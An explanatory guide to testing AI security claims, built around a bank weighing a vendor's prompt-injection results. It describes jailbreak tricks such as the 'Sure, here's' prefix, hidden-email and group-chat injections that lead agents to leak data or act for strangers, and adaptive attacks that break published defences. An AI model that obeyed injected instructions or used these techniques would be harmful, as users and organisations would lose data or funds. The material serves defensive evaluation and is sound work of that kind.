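# Testing AI security claims before relying on them in a new deployment

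## What a security claim covers and what relying on it assumes

A security claim is a statement that an AI system resists specified attacks, by a specified attacker, under specified conditions. These claims come from tests in which developers and the outside testers they invite attack the system and publish how often the attacks worked. A company that builds a product on someone else's model seldom has the staff or the access to repeat the tests, so it applies the published result to its own product, which has different tools, different users and often different attackers. Whether the company can rely on that result depends first on what the original claim covered.

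### How a language model becomes a deployed system

A language model takes in text and writes a continuation. By itself it cannot open an inbox or send anything. To turn it into a product, a developer gives it standing instructions (the system prompt) and wraps it in a harness, software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. When the model writes a request to search the inbox, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads next. An agent is a system that works through a task in many such rounds. Developers usually also add safeguards, such as filters, monitors and confirmation screens. OpenAI warns in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that the choice of harness can determine whether a test reveals a capability at all.

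In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) mentions a request for help with a phishing website and a simple trick for getting such requests through, which is to tell the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's".

In a prompt injection, the user is innocent. An attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the test report released with the model) gives the example of an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and sends the messages out. Real attacks can look routine. In a 2025 attack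 on ChatGPT, the text of which OpenAI has published, the attacker placed the instructions among reminders about role descriptions and budgets, and told the assistant that it had "full authorization" to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system.

A detector is a classifier that screens text for attacks before the model sees it. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) built a simple one for an agent called OpenClaw. It uses pattern matching to flag text that tells the model to ignore its instructions or reveal its hidden prompt.

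Testers summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts judged to have succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them, or about 3%, succeeded. The rate means little unless the reader knows how successes were counted. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26% of its tries against Fable 5.1 and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, and a buyer would react quite differently to each figure.

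### The five parts of a claim

Suppose a vendor reports that its email assistant resisted all of 300 prompt-injection attempts. A bank reads this and wants to use the same model and safeguards in an agent that can make payments. The vendor's claim is, if anything, more exact than most. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

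It still leaves out most of what the bank needs. A security claim has five parts: the configuration, the property, the threat model, the judge and the date. Kaur points out that a measured rate is not a property of the model, because changing the attack procedure or scoring rule changes the rate while the model stays the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also treats safety claims about AI as conditional. One of its sample claims covers a system "for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments", which is a different use from making payments.

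The configuration is the exact system tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) includes in it anything that may materially affect the behaviour under test, including model weights, system prompts, tools, filters, sampling settings, serving software, hardware and routing. A product name specifies very little of this. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Even under one name, more than one model may answer. In the coding test above, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5.1 whenever a safety classifier suspected that a request touched on cyberattacks. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369, and no attack succeeded on those, so the 9.26% reported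 for Fable almost entirely reflects the behaviour of Opus 4.8. The same Anthropic document corrects an earlier mistake by the testing company Gray Swan, which had labelled runs "without thinking" (without written-out reasoning before the answer) although a changed default had left thinking on. Since professional testers can lose track of the configuration, a bank that asks for "the same model and safeguards" should ask for a full list of the configuration's components.

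The next part of a claim is the property, meaning what must not happen. "Resisted prompt injection" could mean that the assistant leaked no secret, sent no mail to strangers, or ignored the planted text altogether. Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and the attack also met set criteria for concealment. That rule is sensible for studying attacks a user would miss, but a bank would also have to count conspicuous ones, since a payment noticed a minute later has still left the account.

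The threat model states the attacker's goals, access, knowledge and budget. Without it, readers can't tell whether 300 attempts were 300 lines copied from a public list or 300 tries by an adaptive attacker, who knows of the defence and adjusts to it. Success rates can differ greatly between attackers. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of its automated attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The success rate against Fable 5.1, fallback included, rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, because the attacker had practised on the scenarios used in the test, and real attackers usually cannot do that. That is fair, but the same description applies to the lower figure, which came from an attacker with the same advantage.

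The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, and its errors can differ from one system to another. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and a judge grades 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge errs towards "success" on one system's outputs and towards "failure" on the other's. When a test finds no successful attacks, the danger is that the judge misses successes and would report zero whether or not the attacks worked. Zhao and colleagues guarded against this by having a model grade each run and then, for goals with a concrete effect, checking outbound mail, transaction records and security settings for that effect. The bank should find out whether the vendor checked the outbox or only read the assistant's replies.

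Finally, a security claim depends on the date of testing. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o markedly more agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the change within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so nobody who had tested "GPT-4o" the week before could tell whether the findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis examined a possible remedy, the "fingerprint", a code that OpenAI returned with its answers to identify the configuration behind them. They sent identical requests to six model names over two months in 2026. Even the most stable name, a dated version that developers treat as fixed, returned 37 different codes. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the codes track, so an outsider cannot tell how many different behaviours they represent.

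The proposed remedy is to split every security claim into two parts. The first is that a certain configuration was tested and had the claimed property. The second is that the system now using that configuration's name is the same configuration. The second part can be false even if the vendor's test was flawless.

### Replication, transfer and reliance

The bank has to answer three separate questions, which people often confuse. The first is about replication, which means repeating a test to learn whether the original result holds under its own stated conditions. In this case, the bank would check whether the assistant really resisted those 300 attempts and would do so again. The second is about transfer, or whether the result still holds in the move from the source deployment, where the vendor tested, to the target deployment, where the bank wants to rely on it. The third is about reliance,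 which means deciding whether what is known about the target is good enough to act on.

Chouldechova and colleagues draw a similar distinction using a medical trial. In their example, 65% of patients on a new drug survived three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Expecting the same results in other patients is an inference. Calling the new drug better is an evaluation that also involves side effects and perhaps price, and a larger sample would not settle those.

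One well-documented agent shows how the answers can differ. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that was given a secret file, fifteen lines of security instructions and a public email address. In three days about 1,600 people sent it 4,000 emails, and none got the secret out. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows prompt injection closely, put the count at 6,000 failed attempts by June. The result looks solid as a record of what happened in that inbox.

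Zhao and colleagues tested the same model and harness with their own set-up and attacks. Planted instructions succeeded in 1 of 50 cases by email and in 15 of 15 by group chat. The chat attacks were simple requests to the agent from a stranger in the group. They succeeded because the harness passed group messages to the model in the user role, as if its owner had sent them, while it marked tool results, including emails, as separate. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but the other four models in the study also failed all fifteen. Anyone who assumed the email result applied to "OpenClaw with Opus 4.6" in general would have badly underestimated the risk from group chat.

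Willison accepts that the attacks have become much harder but still advises against any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. These positions are consistent. Kaur ties the evidence needed to the harm of deploying an unsafe system relative to the harm of an unnecessary delay, so a test result that is more than enough for a hobby inbox can be far too little for a bank.

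### What changes when the assistant can pay

| | Source deployment: the vendor's email assistant | Target deployment: the bank's payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Searches mail, drafts and sends replies | The same, plus looking up payees and making payments |
| Input channels | Incoming email | Email, invoices, supplier websites, staff chat |
| Permissions | One user's mailbox | Company accounts |
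| Attacker's reward | Private correspondence | Money |
| Cost of failure | A leak | A transfer the bank may never recover |

The new tools alone make the bank's configuration different from the vendor's. The harness will also differ, and that by itself can change how often attacks succeed. In one set of tests in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), injections against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 9.5% of the time in one harness and 12.5% in another. The agent's setting can have a much larger effect. VentureBeat, reporting on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, gives a success rate of zero over 200 attempts for the same model in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

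An agent's permissions determine what an attacker can gain from a successful injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an agent that asks the user for confirmation before it completes a purchase. If the vendor's assistant paused in the same way before sending mail, the 300 clean results may be partly due to a person checking its actions, and an agent that pays invoices overnight would run without that check. Attackers will also invest more time and money when they expect a larger reward. Someone who hopes to read private mail may give up after an afternoon, while a fraudster who expects a six-figure transfer can afford to rent the same model and practice the attack.

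### Reasoning from the test to the deployment

According to Kaur, a test result supports a claim about a deployment only if there were enough trials, the test inputs represent what the deployed system will receive, and the result generalises beyond the particular attacks tried. The vendor's 300 attempts have to meet all three conditions, and doing better than necessary on one does not make up for falling short on another.

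A test needs enough trials to tell a safe system from one that passed by luck. The rarer the failure the bank cares about, the more trials it needs. The number also depends on what the vendor counted as a trial. Three hundred attempts could be thirty attack ideas in ten wordings each, which is much less evidence than three hundred different ideas.

Representative inputs are harder to find. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used attack benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur concedes that those queries were mostly ordinary use, and that attacks ought to look different. A large public collection of real attacks would be the right comparison, but Kaur knows of none. The inputs in the email challenge were unrepresentative for a different reason. After a few hundred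 attacks, Irarrázaval's agent began to skip messages as probable injections, and around the 500th it noted in its memory that this was probably a coordinated security exercise. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may change its behaviour. The bank's agent would receive one forged invoice among thousands of genuine ones, with nothing to make it suspicious.

Even a large and realistic test covers only the attacks somebody thought of. A model can learn to refuse a certain wording without becoming more resistant to the idea behind it, and Kaur points to published attacks that succeeded by putting a request into the past tense, another language, a code or a role-play. The bank's more specific worry is that the vendor's attackers may only have tried to make the assistant reveal something, and never to alter one detail of a legitimate task, as a thief going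 after a payment would. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* includes tests of a similar attack, in which planted text redirected confidential legal correspondence to the wrong recipient. It worked up to 88.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 running in OpenClaw. The vendor may also not have tested attacks that build up slowly. Most of the emails in Irarrázaval's challenge were one-off attempts, and Irarrázaval considers an attacker who builds rapport over twenty exchanges more dangerous than one who sends twenty variations at once.

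## Repeating the original test, with the same attacks and with stronger ones

The bank can check whether the vendor's result holds for the vendor's own assistant before asking whether it carries over to payments. The bank can do this first check in four ways, each more demanding than the last.

| Step | If the original result holds up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the released attacks and scripts | The published number follows from the published materials | The materials are incomplete or broken, or the number was wrong |
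| Repeat the test with fresh samples | The number was not a lucky draw | It depended on chance, or on one particular batch of attacks |
| Have an independent team rebuild the test from its description | The number does not depend on the first team's unstated choices | One team made a mistake, or the description leaves out something important |
| Let an adaptive attacker try | The system withstood this attacker with this budget | The system is breakable, whatever the earlier steps showed |

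### Rerunning the released materials

Even the easiest step, repeating the original test, often fails in security research. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking 744 papers on AI and security, published at four leading conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 of the papers came with code or data, as Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) recount in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*. Olszewski's team got 46% of those materials to run, and 20% of the code they tested reproduced the published results.

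In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) found similar problems in a newer field, where AI agents write code to demonstrate known software flaws. Of 104 papers, 59 had materials that outsiders could still reach. Chen tried 18 of these. Ten ran as supplied, and an eleventh ran after Chen installed missing software.

False reports of success were a bigger problem than getting code to run. Chen also ran all 102 cases in one benchmark, each of which should trigger a particular flaw, and then repeated some of them on software whose developers had already fixed that flaw. In 20 of 30 such checks, the script still reported success. One script passed the program an empty value, which crashes any version, fixed or not. When Chen fed harmless input to 19 cases, 7 still reported success. By the time of publication, only two cases had passed every check, though some checks were unfinished.

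An exact rerun can therefore reproduce a meaningless number. Similar controls for the vendor's 300 attempts would take little effort. The bank could run the same attacks with the safeguards switched off. If the attacks still fail, they were too weak to test the safeguards. The bank could also plant an instruction that the assistant is bound to follow, and check whether the judge detects that the assistant followed it.

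Some testers keep their materials secret. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, withhold their attack prompts, templates and code, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly to stop developers from tuning their models to the test. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review the evidence, but an ordinary customer has to trust an auditor or rebuild the test.

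### Running it again with fresh samples

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an attack that failed once may work the next time. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured this kind of variation in AI attackers. Four models each attacked the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times, with the same instructions. One model broke into all of the server's services in 85 runs, and the others did so in 61, 56 and 25.

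Earlier studies of this kind typically ran each model one to ten times. With only three runs of the 56-in-100 model, there is about a one-in-four chance that all three end the same way, and a tester could easily conclude that the model always succeeds or always fails.

Some of the variation came from the testing conditions rather than the models. During the tests of Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's servers were overloaded, and 91 of 1,135 requests returned errors. These errors cut short 39 of the 100 runs, and an early draft of the study counted them as refusals to attack. The same mistake would be worse in a test of defences, where a request that never reached the model could be counted as an attack that the model resisted. Erdem also found that the test software had never set Claude's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0 while the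 other models ran at 0.3.

A tester who runs a model on local machines can replay a test exactly if the random seeds, hardware and software stay the same. Hosted models can change under the same name, as GPT-4o did, so Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat results from hosted models as "timestamp-anchored measurements" in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research that includes its own tests. If the bank reruns the vendor's test six months later and gets a different number, the cause may be chance, a changed model or an error in the original. More runs can rule out chance, but they can't recover the model as it was six months ago. Repeating the test at regular intervals from the start would at least show when the results shifted.

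The fresh samples should include new attacks as well as new runs of the original ones. If the vendor drew its 300 attempts from a larger collection, or generated them from templates, the bank can draw or generate 300 more. If the new attacks succeed much more often, that would suggest the vendor had tuned its safeguards to the old ones.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Suppose each attempt against a system has a 1% chance of success. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Two testers could therefore honestly report success rates of 1% and 63% for the same system, if one measures success per attempt and the other per 100 attempts.

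Chouldechova and colleagues explain such discrepancies by treating an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. The threat model defines that probability, so it has to specify the attacker's goals and means, what counts as success, and how often each goal comes up. The tester also has to specify how to combine single attempts into a result for each goal. Comparing two success rates makes sense only if they estimate matching quantities and the tests measure both accurately. People who test AI systems often make comparisons similar to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

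In one of their examples, Huang and colleagues reported that a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established method. The established method got one answer per request, while the new one generated 392 under 49 different settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would include at least one success 98% of the time.

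Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, collecting 49 answers to each request under every setting. Repeated tries produced many more successes, as the original study had found. But the success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, which partly contradicts the original claim that some settings make the model more vulnerable. They also re-examined a comparison of 17 jailbreaks, in which the jailbreaks had about 50 tries per request and the undisguised requests had one. When the undisguised requests also got 50 tries, at a high temperature, they succeeded 83% of the time. The best jailbreak had scored 88%, though with a slightly different judge.

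That second set of requests also included harmless ones labeled as harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. If a model answers that request, the test wrongly records a successful attack, and no change in counting would fix this.

Converting a rate per attempt into a rate per scenario is also riskier than the 63% example suggests, because attempts may not all have the same chance of success. Suppose two assistants are each tested on 100 scenarios. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt in every scenario. The second always fails in one scenario and never in the others. The attack success rate is 1% per attempt for both, but after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will have broken about 63 scenarios on the first assistant and only one on the second. The bank should ask for the results for each scenario.

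### Changing only the judge

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, kept the attacks and answers fixed and changed the judge. They used Garak, a popular open-source tool that sends prepared attacks to a model and scores its answers. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models, three times each, and collected about 23,000 answers. Garak's own judges, mostly simple rules that look for certain words or patterns, scored the answers, and then a language model, Grok 4.1, scored the same ones.

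Garak's judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories. They disagreed on more than half the answers in six categories, including one where they disagreed on 97%. To find out which was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, judge the answers in the 22 disputed categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with Garak's judges 72% of the time and with Grok 89% of the time. The researchers estimate that the choice of judge can shift a reported success rate by up to 33% in either direction.

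The accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2 being right. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with it on 93%, which is encouraging, but the sample is small and reflects one person's judgement. It's better to keep some simple rules than to replace them all with a language model. Garak's rules did better than Grok in four categories, and overall accuracy was highest when the team replaced only 17 of the judges.

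The same judge can also produce very different results depending on what it is given to read. Hong and colleagues took saved answers to one jailbreak and scored them with the HarmBench judge, a model that reads a description of the harmful behaviour along with the answer. When they supplied the full text of the attack as the description, the judge marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful, depending on the version of the attack. When they supplied the original harmful request instead, it marked 3% to 18%. A different judge that was given only the answers marked 27% to 61%. Without human labels, nobody can tell which of these results is the most accurate.

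Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If the true success rate is *a*, and the judge catches a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of failures, the expected measured rate is *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 70% of those but also flags 2% of the failures. The measured rate will be about 2.7%, and roughly three quarters of the reported successes will be false alarms. Maple and colleagues found that their model judges tended to make this kind of error, marking safe answers as unsafe. The vendor reported zero successes, so its judge can only have erred by missing some. The bank should therefore ask for a sample of the supposedly failed attacks and read them.

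### Rebuilding the test, and the record this requires

A team that rebuilds a test from a written description has to fill in whatever the description leaves out. For example, some jailbreaks use a helper model to write part of the attack. Hong and colleagues tried one of these against the model Qwen3-8B with four helpers, and its success rate ranged from 27% to 61%. Two of the helpers sometimes refused to take part, and each refusal counted as a failed attack. A team that knew only the name of the attack could have measured any success rate in that range, depending on the helper it chose.

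Hong and colleagues also rebuilt nine defences and tested them under the same conditions. One of them, RPO, adds an optimised safety text to the prompt. By their main judge's count, attacks succeeded on average 3.2 percentage points more often with RPO than without it. A second judge showed no clear average effect, and a third, which only checks whether an answer begins like a refusal, showed an average improvement of 2 points. But the effect varied widely by attack. RPO reduced the success of two attacks by 36 points each and made several others more successful. A customer facing mainly those two attacks could reasonably want it, but these results don't support a general claim that it protects against jailbreaks.

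A rebuilt test can also show a lower success rate because the model misunderstands the attacks, rather than because the system is safer. Ministral-8B, a small model, complied with 55% of plain harmful requests but only 25%, on average, of the same requests in jailbreak form. Hong and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to understand a disguised request at all. Maple and colleagues found that three large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, and they list misunderstanding as one possible reason. The bank may lose this accidental protection if it upgrades to a more capable model.

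OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators and the records that Hong and colleagues keep overlap a good deal. Together with the mistakes above, they suggest that another team needs at least the following:

- the exact claim, what counts as a success, and whether the rate is per attempt or per scenario
- the full configuration, including default settings that nobody chose
- every attack, successful or not, along with how the testers selected or generated it and any helper model they used
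- the system's full outputs and tool actions, so that others can score them again
- the judge's version and instructions, the text it read, and its error rate on each system tested
- errors, timeouts and discarded runs, with the rule for counting them
- the date and time of each run
- the attacker's budget, knowledge of the defences and feedback from the system
- checks for other distortions, such as a model noticing that it was being tested

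Testers sometimes have good reasons to keep part of this from the public, but they can still give it to a customer or an auditor in confidence. If the vendor never saved the assistant's outputs, nobody can check the original scoring, and the bank would have to pay for a new test.

### Letting the attacker adapt

Even if all the steps so far confirm a result, a determined attacker could still overturn it within hours. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how often this happens. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

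Three of the defences added or rearranged text in the prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, and four were detectors. The other two relied on something the attacker wasn't supposed to know. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions, the instructions for them probably came from text the attacker planted.

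The team chose an attack method to suit each defence. For most of the prompt-injection defences, they used an automated search. A language model wrote a candidate injection, the defended system processed it, and a second model scored how close it had come to working. The first model then used this feedback to write better candidates, for up to 800 queries per scenario. Against other defences, they trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

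The table shows how two models did on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The "fixed" columns show how often a standard, unchanging injection worked, and the "adaptive" columns show the share of scenarios in which the automated search found an injection that worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
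|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

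In the GPT-5 Mini columns, no fixed attack succeeded against any of the defences, but none succeeded against the model without a defence either. A clean result against fixed attacks can therefore be worthless as evidence for a defence, even though the vendor of any of these defences could have truthfully advertised that no attack got through.

The other defences did no better. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injections, and its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues got 5% with a fixed attack on their own selection of scenarios, so the original result roughly replicated. Their adaptive search then succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two other defences that rely on training. They also succeeded every time against Data Sentinel,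 the other defence that relies on a secret.

Human competitors did even better than the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because many people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best scored 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search. The failure of an automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a skilled person would fail too.

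Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand. The check was justified because one attacking model had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo the phrase but showed nothing about the defence.

There are several reasons not to apply these figures directly to the bank. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which few real attackers can. The models date from 2025. The team left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic for agents at the time, but payments are what the bank cares about. They also skipped defences in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, since most of their attacks could not work against these. Some defences also helped on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%, although results varied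 a lot between runs of the search.

None of this justifies the original claims, most of which implied that attacks almost never work. Hong and colleagues also found later that RPO gave little or no average benefit across 20 attacks. But surviving an adaptive test would not have proved the defences secure. Nasr and colleagues say that the most such a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

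### Why the attacker's budget belongs in the claim

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as fundamentally secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors. OpenAI also asks for the strongest credible attack, but within a defined budget. It warns that too small a budget hides real weaknesses, while too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe an attack is.

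Nasr and colleagues' standard is the right one for a general claim that a defence is robust. The bank has a narrower decision to make, and needs to know how much effort an attack would take. In their results, the measured success rate depends heavily on when the test stops. With MELON protecting GPT-5 Mini, the search eventually succeeded in 71% of scenarios, but half of those successes took more than 110 queries. A tester who stopped at 110 would have reported about 36%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same defence, half the successes came within 20 queries.

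More resources can keep helping attackers well beyond that point. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test of how well AI agents carry out simulated cyberattacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. When performance is still rising, the measured success rate is only a lower bound on what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

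A budget also lets the bank estimate what a successful attack would cost an attacker. If each attempt costs 50 cents and works 1% of the time, a success costs $50 on average. A 1% success rate therefore offers little protection when a successful attack could yield a six-figure transfer.

The budget for an attack includes knowledge and tools as well as money and queries. Against the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when it used no information about the defence and in 95% when it used full information. For GPT-5.5, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on all the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and they built a custom harness that reapplied it automatically over long tasks.

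For the bank, the most important distinction is between practice and live attempts. A fraudster who sends the bank 800 suspicious invoices will probably attract attention, but one who practises on a private copy of the agent can make 800 attempts unnoticed and send the bank only the invoice that worked. The vendor's claim should give separate limits for practice and live attempts, for example: "Attackers who knew our safeguards and had 800 practice queries per scenario on an identical copy, followed by one live attempt, caused an unauthorised email in 2 of 40 scenarios." This is less impressive than a claim of 300 failed attempts, but the bank could use it to work out what such an attack would cost and compare that with what a thief might gain.

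## How much a clean test result can prove

Even if the vendor's result is accurate and all 300 attempts failed to produce an unauthorised email, the success rate could still be above zero. An attack that works once in a thousand tries has a 74% chance of failing 300 times in a row. A short calculation shows how high the rate could be, but only if the attempts meet certain conditions, which attackers are good at violating.

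### The highest rate that zero successes leave open

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume that *p* is the same for every attempt and that the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out a value of *p* at 95% confidence if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the one for which

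(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If 300 independent attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence | Successes in 10,000 real attempts at that rate |
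|---|---|---|
| 129 | 2.3% | 230 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 14 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

The vendor's clean result is therefore compatible with anything from zero to about 99 successful attacks in 10,000 attempts. To rule out a success rate above 1 in 10,000, the vendor would need about a hundred times as many clean attempts.

The first row of the table matches a real result. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a true success rate of 2.3% is still possible. In a separate, more general test by Gray Swan, attacks on the same model succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

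The calculation accounts only for chance. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that confidence intervals don't correct for systematic measurement errors. If the vendor's judge detects 70% of real successes, the highest possible rate rises from 0.99% to about 1.4%. If the judge can't detect a certain kind of success, extra attempts won't reveal it.

The limit also applies only to the mix of attacks in the test. Kaur shows that a clean result places no limit on the rate in deployment unless some assumption links the test to the deployment. A test without forged invoices would still come out clean even if they worked every time against the bank's agent.

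### Ten wordings of one attack

If the vendor's 300 attempts were thirty ideas worded ten ways each, they were not independent, because a system that resists one wording of an idea will probably resist the other nine. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wordings per idea and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between results for the same idea.

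With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts are worth about 158 independent ones, and the highest possible rate rises to about 1.9%. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 55, and the limit is roughly 5%. If all ten wordings always succeed or fail together, the attempts are worth only 30, and the limit is 9.5%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the final figure.

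A test with no successes can't show how strongly the results for different wordings of an idea are correlated, because every result is the same. The vendor could estimate this by running the attacks with the safeguards off and checking whether those wordings succeed together, although the safeguards might change the pattern.

Published results often omit the information readers need to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which flagged 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and in one of the flagged cases about half the responses were bad. The report didn't give the total number of bad responses, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one.

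### Adaptive attackers have no fixed success rate

The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same, but an adaptive attacker works to raise it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured this effect in early 2025 and reported it in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks in AgentDojo and tried them on others, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking settings, which they weren't designed for.

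That model is now old, and newer ones resist attacks much better, but the calculation still has the same problem. More attempts with the old attack would have made the 11% estimate more precise, but would not have helped predict the new attack's success rate.

Repeated attempts also raise the success rate less than the formula predicts when some tasks are harder than others. When CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula predicts nearly 100%.

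Real attackers can also reuse an attack that works. The bank might see no successful attacks for months and then dozens in a day, after somebody finds an invoice text that works and sends it repeatedly. The attacker may have found that text by attacking another company's system. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that succeeded against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but that those that succeeded against weak models seldom worked on resistant ones.

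Kaur therefore counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each building on the replies to the last. A second trial requires someone else to start afresh, without the first expert's notes. If five such campaigns all fail, the formula above still allows a success rate of up to 45% per campaign. This limit doesn't account for the experts' skill, so their failures may be stronger evidence than it suggests.

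### How far a clean result should shift belief

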